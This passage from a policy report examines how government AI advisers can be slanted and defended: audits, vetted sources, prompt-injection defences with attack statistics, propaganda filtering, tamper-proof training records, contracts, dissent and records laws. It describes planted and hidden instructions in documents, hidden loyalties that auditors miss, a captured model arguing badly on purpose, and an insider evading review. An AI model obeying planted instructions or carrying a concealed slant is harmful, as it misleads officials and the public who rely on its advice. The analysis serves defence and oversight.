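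Developers also have a lot to lose by annoying these evaluators. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also decides on export licences for the chips the industry depends on. The Justice Department and the FTC enforce competition law.

The Foundation's example of a government using such leverage comes from the other party. During the pandemic, Biden's officials pressed social media companies to remove posts that the officials considered misinformation, while publicly raising the possibility of new legal liability and antitrust scrutiny. Two courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and didn't decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional. The case shows that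 administrations of either party will pressure companies that control what people read, but not that any administration has asked for a loyal model.

The argument is right about incentives, but the executive is less united than it assumes. Career officials leak, and a new president would welcome evidence that the last one had tampered with the government's AI. But a new president could find that evidence only after an election, when the model might already have been advising officials for years.

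The Foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. The Foundation suggests that, in the meantime, researchers and nonprofits could start auditing commercial models, which are largely what congressional offices use.

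Such a body would remove one conflict of interest but introduce others. Members of Congress also have party leaders, donors and elections to consider, and AI companies lobby them heavily. A legislative auditor would check carefully whether a model favoured the president, especially when the other party controlled Congress, but might check less carefully whether it favoured an industry that funded both parties. When one party held both Congress and the White House, the auditor might not look very hard for either bias. The GAO head's 15-year term helps, but the president makes the appointment, with the Senate's consent. In Britain or Germany, where the government normally has a majority in parliament, an auditor answering to the legislature would need even stronger protection.

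An evaluator would need access as much as independence. If it could only ask the model questions, it would be in the same position as the team that failed in 2025, so the law would have to give it the weights, the training data and enough skilled staff to use them. But as the Foundation itself points out, anyone with enough access to verify a model can also use that access to shape it. This risk applies as much to an auditor working for Congress as to one working for the president. Publishing the questions and the standard for a fair answer would limit the risk, but developers could then train their models to pass, so the auditor would have to keep some questions secret.

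The Foundation hopes that developers will cooperate, because regular audits would let them truthfully tell an overbearing official that nobody could insert a hidden loyalty without detection. No developer could truthfully say that today. In the hardest part of Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the auditing agent missed the hidden behaviour more than three times in four. A developer could still say that an insertion might be discovered and that the auditor would not be working for the official who had asked for it.

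## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

An audit can find a slant only after it has reached the AI adviser, so governments also need ways to keep slanted material out and to limit the damage when it gets in. Researchers have tested defences against hidden instructions fairly thoroughly but have hardly tested the other protections on policy advice. Several protections also give someone new power over the advice, and a lobby can then try to capture that person instead.

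| Route | Protection | Testing so far | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sources | Vetted collections, funder labels, counting independent sources | Almost none in a ministry | Whoever approves the sources |
| Hidden instructions | Separating instructions from documents | Many thousands of simulated attacks | Whoever decides which text to trust |
| Skewed training data | Filters and secure records | One developer used a propaganda filter but did not measure its effect | Whoever writes the blocklist |
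| The vendor's contract | Audit rights, notice of changes, portability, public models | Public models exist; the clauses are mostly proposals | The auditor, or the government as owner |
| Unnoticed influence on officials | Second models, structured dissent, logs | Experiments on warnings; a few records requests | Whoever decides what to release |

### Choosing what the adviser may read

The simplest defence against planted pages is to limit the adviser's searches to a fixed, vetted collection of sources, such as official statistics, legislation and academic journals. It then won't retrieve Parscale's sites, however closely they match the question. But the collection may contain nothing about one county's power grid, and an official in a hurry may then turn to a public chatbot. Trusted sites can also carry an interested party's claims, as Sangamon County's page about its data centre does,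 so somebody has to vet documents as well as websites.

A vetted collection also makes lobbying easier in one way. A data-centre association would only need to get an institute it funds onto the approved list, instead of producing thousands of web pages. A minister who wanted the exemption could remove a consumer group from the list. Publishing the list, with a reason for each change, would make both tactics easier to spot.

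A ministry could instead let its model keep using the open web and label what it retrieves. Clock Tower X's filings name its websites, so software could check each retrieved page against the Justice Department's register and attach the funder's name before the model reads the passage. This would be cheap, and the model would see the funder's name even when the page's own label is in a footer that isn't retrieved with the passage. Nobody seems to have tested whether models or officials would then discount the material by the right amount. Domestic lobbies also don't have to file a list of their websites.

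The same information would let the system count funders instead of pages. Suppose it retrieves five passages, three from sites that one lobby pays for and two from unconnected sources. The lobby has a majority if the system counts pages, but is only one of three funders if it counts those instead.

Software might also recognise propaganda by its content, which would help when a known story appears on a new site. *SWARM* (2026) provides data that could train such software. It searched four search engines in nine languages for 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, and people labelled whether each of the 2,183 documents found supported the narrative. A detector trained on these labels would learn to recognise those narratives, but it would be little use against a lobby whose pages are accurate and measured in tone but leave out the lost revenue.

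### Keeping instructions apart from documents

The usual defence against prompt injection marks which text the model may obey. As *SecPO* (2026) explains, the software puts the official's request and the outside document in messages of different types. The developer then trains the model on documents with planted instructions, rewarding it for following only the request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes methods that change the prompt instead of training the model. One transforms the document so that it can't be mistaken for an instruction, and another keeps changing the separators around it so that an attacker can't predict them.

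Attacks on the best models now rarely succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted attack in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

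Even with no successful attacks in 129 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and a lobby needs only one success. *Heads of Security* (October 2026) calls the problem largely unsolved because adaptive attackers keep getting past even extensively tested systems. OpenAI has said that developers may never fully solve it.

The most successful defence in one test would not help much with policy advice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets and learned from its failures. It sent more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. That code could search each answer for a known secret, but it couldn't search policy advice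 for a missing argument about lost revenue.

Defences can also make a model ignore text that it needs for its task. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted questions in documents and gave models a separate task, such as listing every university mentioned. One planted question asked which state Stanford University is in. A model that answered "California" had treated the question as an instruction. A model that added Stanford to its list had correctly read the question as part of the text, and one that left Stanford out had ignored the passage. Most tests count the last two responses as equally safe.

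| Model | Did not obey the planted text | Did not throw it away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a training defence | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

None of the 48 set-ups did well on both measures. Letting models reason for longer helped most. At the highest setting, it raised the first measure by an average of 12.6 points and lowered the second by only 0.9. The models are at least a generation old, and the planted questions were not adapted to the defence, as a determined attacker's would be.

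The second column especially matters for a ministry summarising a consultation, because most honest submissions contain requests. Suppose one instruction-like passage in 100 is hostile, and obeying the other 99 does no harm. At the rates for Llama, adding SecAlign prevents about 0.5 hijacks per 100 passages (0.515 × 1) but discards about 25 additional honest ones (0.255 × 99). SecAlign is then worth using only if a hijack does more than about 49 times as much harm as a lost passage. That may well be true of a system that can make payments, but it is less obvious for a summary that an official will check. The defence may also harm a resident who writes "reject this exemption" more than a trade association whose lawyers never use the imperative.

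Ministries can reduce the problem without settling on one defence. The system could list every passage it classifies as suspicious for an official to read. Software could also compare a file's text with what appears on the printed page, which would expose instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

### How TildeOpen filtered out Russian propaganda

TildeOpen is an open model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of it, which they believe no developer had done before. They had good reason to worry, because they had about 77.5 billion tokens of Russian text, compared with 9.8 billion in Latvian.

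They first removed whole websites, in every language, using blocklists that included the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They still found strongly anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 topics based on which words tend to appear together. They then deleted the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

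Bergmanis and colleagues argue that the law makes Russian writing on these subjects one-sided. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison. That is a fair reason to treat the text differently, but deleting a topic is crude because it removes an exiled journalist's report on the war along with the state's version.

The filter probably missed a lot too. Waight's team found that other sites freely copy Chinese state media. If sites copy Russian state media as freely, blocking domains catches only a small part of that content. TildeOpen also had no topic filter for other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues justify this omission by saying that text in those languages comes from countries with a plurality of views. That is doubtful for Turkish, one of the model's training languages, because Turkey enforces laws against criticising the authorities.

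Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers, because the developers couldn't afford to train a second version without it and didn't test for political bias. They accept that some propaganda probably remains and that the filter may have removed cultural nuance found in Russian forums. TildeOpen therefore shows that a small developer can filter this way, but not whether the filtering works.

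The developers said they had no suitable bias tests for Baltic and Finno-Ugric languages. The Institute of the Estonian Language has since released a test that fills part of the gap. The institute put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in three languages, using neutral, biased and manipulative wording, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Anthropic's models scored highest, but one of its Claude models also graded the answers, after disinformation experts had validated it. Models from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third, so buying a European model does not in itself provide protection.

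The institute publishes its data on an open leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*. A researcher could train two small models, one with Tilde's filter and one without, tune both to answer questions and run them through the same test. That would cost far less than retraining TildeOpen.

The filter also gives power to whoever writes the lists. European and Latvian authorities restricted many of the websites, and the developers chose the topics. A government less tolerant of critics could use the same two steps to remove opposition newspapers and every document about corruption.

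### Records of who changed what

Someone inside the company can also tamper with the filters or the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record where each document came from, log every change to it, and store these records where nobody can overwrite them. More than one person should have to approve a change to the data, the filters or the live model. Staff should also check periodically that the filters still catch known bad samples.

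Requiring two signatures would make it harder for a lone employee to do what somebody did to Grok in May 2025, but only if software enforces the requirement, since that person got around xAI's review process. Two signatures don't help when the owner wants the system slanted, because both signatories work for the owner.

Full training records are expensive to store. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a snapshot of the model at every training step, but expect storage to be a major bottleneck. TildeOpen, for example, has 30 billion parameters, which take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it processed 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4.7 million. Saving all of its roughly 425,000 steps would take about 25 petabytes, and TildeOpen is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Saving one step in 1,000 would take about 25 terabytes, which is affordable, but someone could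 tamper with the model between snapshots.

They also suggest dividing the filtering work between teams, so that no insider knows how to evade the whole pipeline, but this creates a new weak point. They concede that it would concentrate power in the few people who do know the whole pipeline, and that it could make the filters worse.

Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to test the model at each stage of training, using both its answers and its internals, which would help investigators trace a new bias to the data behind it. They warn that many security measures slow developers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. So they want the American government to publish voluntary standards. It would also organise exercises in which intelligence agencies probe developers' security and private firms try to poison those developers' models, though all these measures are still proposals.

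### What a contract can require

A ministry can't inspect a vendor's records unless the contract allows it. An audit clause should at least cover the system prompt, the retrieval settings and the logs, and let the ministry's own testers ask the system as many questions as they need. Large vendors may refuse access to the model's weights, or charge heavily for it.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for the right to check, as the sparse FactSheets showed. Kuehnert and colleagues report that agencies treat security certificates as a sign of quality because nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour. One official they interviewed got an honest, imperfect answer from a vendor that knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Vendors may say less if an audit clause makes them expect every answer to become evidence, so a ministry will probably need both friendly conversations and the right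 to check.

IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from an international engineers' association, sets out a process for public bodies buying AI, from defining the problem to carrying out the contract. Buyers who follow it must define the tool's purpose before looking at products, which makes it harder for a vendor to write the requirements. But because the standard covers only the process, it can't define what makes a briefing on electricity tax fair, and there seems to be no published study of whether buyers who use it get better systems.

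The contract should also require notice of changes to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would secretly modify requests or steer the model to avoid helping people develop frontier AI. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after an outcry, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Users whose requests trigger the safeguards now visibly get an older model. Anthropic presented the measure as a safeguard, but it would also have hindered anyone building a rival to Claude.

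People could object because Anthropic had published the plan. Otherwise they might not have noticed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering them. New versions can also be worse in ways a ministry needs to know about. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists weaker blocking of prompt injection among the new model's safety regressions, although Mythos 5 did well on Gray Swan's test.

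A useful contract clause would require the vendor to state the exact version with every answer, announce changes in advance and keep the old version running while the ministry repeats its tests. The ministry would pay for two versions during the overlap, and the clause would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

Portability means a buyer can take its saved prompts, projects and document connections to another supplier. In the earlier example of a ministry with 10,000 users, switching cost £3 million, including £900,000 for reconnecting document stores and rebuilding workflows. If a portability clause cut that part to £300,000, the total would fall to £2.4 million. The ministry already pays £2 million extra to stay, so it would leave after noticing £400,000 of harm instead of £1 million. Retraining staff would still cost £1.6 million, which a contract can do little to reduce.

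A government can also pay for a model of its own, and TildeOpen gives some idea of the price. A private company built it, but with EU and Latvian funding and time on LUMI, a European public supercomputer. Training used 768 graphics processors for about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 81 days. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about $3 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

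For that money, Latvians got a model that writes their language with fewer than one error per 100 words. Google's Gemma 2, an open model of similar size, made almost ten. But TildeOpen scored 59.9% on a translated test of general knowledge, compared with 69.3% for Gemma 2, which is well behind current commercial models. A ministry that switched to a public model today would probably get more control but weaker analysis. The government would also own the model, and could slant it in all the ways an owner can. Publishing the weights, as Tilde did, at least lets outsiders test for slant.

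### Second opinions and dissent

Even with good contracts and filters, some slanted advice will reach officials. Germany's federal guidelines on AI and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School both recommend that officials try several prompts for the same task, and AlgorithmWatch supports this advice. This helps when a prompt's wording happens to skew the answer, but if the model's owner has built in a preference, officials need a second model from a company with different interests.

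Structured dissent gives someone the job of arguing against the recommendation. AI could do much of this work, since all six models Pradhan's team tested could argue either side at full strength when asked. The ministry should use a different vendor's model for the opposing case, because a captured model could argue it badly on purpose.

The cost of dissent is modest. If it takes half an hour per briefing at £40 an hour, 1,000 briefings cost £20,000. In the earlier example, a slanted adviser changed 30 decisions in 1,000 briefings. If dissent reversed a third of those changes, or 10 decisions, each correction would cost £2,000. Nobody has measured the proportion dissent would reverse, but the experiment in which a warning about motive halved a chatbot's influence suggests a third isn't absurd.

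Most official guidance is much vaguer. Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs". AlgorithmWatch points out that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. An official who only skims a briefing before approving it still counts as a human in the loop. AlgorithmWatch proposes that officials treat each output as a first draft reflecting choices they didn't make, and show how they challenged or accepted those choices. It acknowledges that this adds work and that, without a legal duty, only diligent officials may do it.

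### Can the public see the prompts?

Logs of what officials asked AI systems would let outsiders check for influence that the officials missed. Requests for these logs have had mixed results. Steve Zansberg's article *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026) describes the American cases.

| Place | What people asked for | Result |
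|---|---|---|
| UK | Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts | Government released a short list, then refused broader requests |
| Germany | Prompts of the digital and research ministers | Each ministry said its minister had not used chatbots in that role |
| Germany | Prompts of the chancellor | Answer overdue when AlgorithmWatch wrote |
| Washington State | ChatGPT records from two cities | Released |
| Texas | Transport department staff's ChatGPT conversations | Released |
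| US federal government | Prompts that the housing department and the Department of Government Efficiency used in making policy | Both refused |
| Colorado Springs | The mayor's chatbot conversations | Refused |

The Washington records show why logs are worth having. Reporters learned from them that city staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents and summarise public comments, and that half of one mayor's letter to state authorities came from it word for word. The records also led to allegations that staff had used prompts to rig a bid. Testing the model could not have uncovered this, because the alleged misconduct was in the prompts staff wrote.

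The American refusals to release prompts rely mainly on the exemption for internal deliberation, which lets officials work through ideas in private before deciding. Officials often use prompts this way, so the argument is partly reasonable. Officials who expect their prompts to be published may also move to private accounts. But the exemption would also cover the prompts that matter most. As of September 2026, no American court had published a decision on how records laws apply to chatbot conversations.

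Releasing the logs also carries a risk that supporters of release tend to overlook. Auditors need to see officials' real questions, but a lobby could use the same list to write web pages that match them. Keeping full logs, giving auditors immediate access and publishing after the decision would let auditors use the questions before lobbies could. If the logs were central and searchable, Britain's technology department could also no longer use cost as an excuse for not looking for its ministers' logs.

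### Whether the law reaches text written for machines

Lobbying laws mostly cover contact between people. America's Lobbying Disclosure Act bases its registration requirement on communications with officials and excludes material published to the general public. A trade association's web page is therefore not a lobbying contact, even if an aide's chatbot uses it to write a briefing. Work on the page can count as lobbying only if it supports direct contacts. Britain's register is even narrower and covers only consultants who communicate personally with ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients.

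The Foreign Agents Registration Act is broader because it covers material that a foreign government's agent distributes in the United States. That is why Clock Tower X had to register and label its sites. But this duty applies only to the agent, so the Act doesn't require an AI company to repeat the label when its chatbot summarises a labelled page. The Act is also no help against the Pravda network, which operates from Moscow.

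Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which started in July 2025, has a more promising test. It covers political communications to the public that a foreign power directs, unless it is reasonably clear that they come from that power. A line in a website's footer may make the source clear to visitors, but not to someone who sees only a chatbot's answer. Legislators could address this by requiring a machine-readable source label on each page and requiring AI companies to show it to users. They could also extend lobbying registers to cover spending on content for AI systems. Both changes would cost honest lobbyists little, but nobody has tried them, and covert operations would ignore them.

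Caputo makes a broader proposal to adapt the rules by which American courts review agencies' decisions. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, but the record that a court sees doesn't have to explain how those systems worked. Caputo would add a Model and System Dossier that documents each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an agency had used AI to sort comments on an air-quality rule, the rule's opponents could find out which model it used and how often that model missed a theme.

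Caputo's second proposal, a material-model-change trigger, would specify when updating a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, which would require the agency to go through a formal process again. The third, deference to audit, would have judges give more weight to decisions from agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. Caputo expects this to save work overall, because an agency could reuse one audit across many decisions.

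The dossier is the best of the three ideas because it would create evidence that barely exists today. Deference to audit is riskier. Auditing tools still miss many hidden behaviours, so a court could defer to a clean audit of a captured system. Interested parties would also have a strong reason to capture the auditor. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let presidents remove the heads of previously independent agencies, which makes it harder to protect an auditor within the executive branch from presidential control.

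Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic system with today's technology, after testing it in each field, but no legislature or court has adopted it. It would also apply only to decisions that courts review, so the dossier would not include, for example, a minister's conversation with a chatbot before deciding which taxes to cut.
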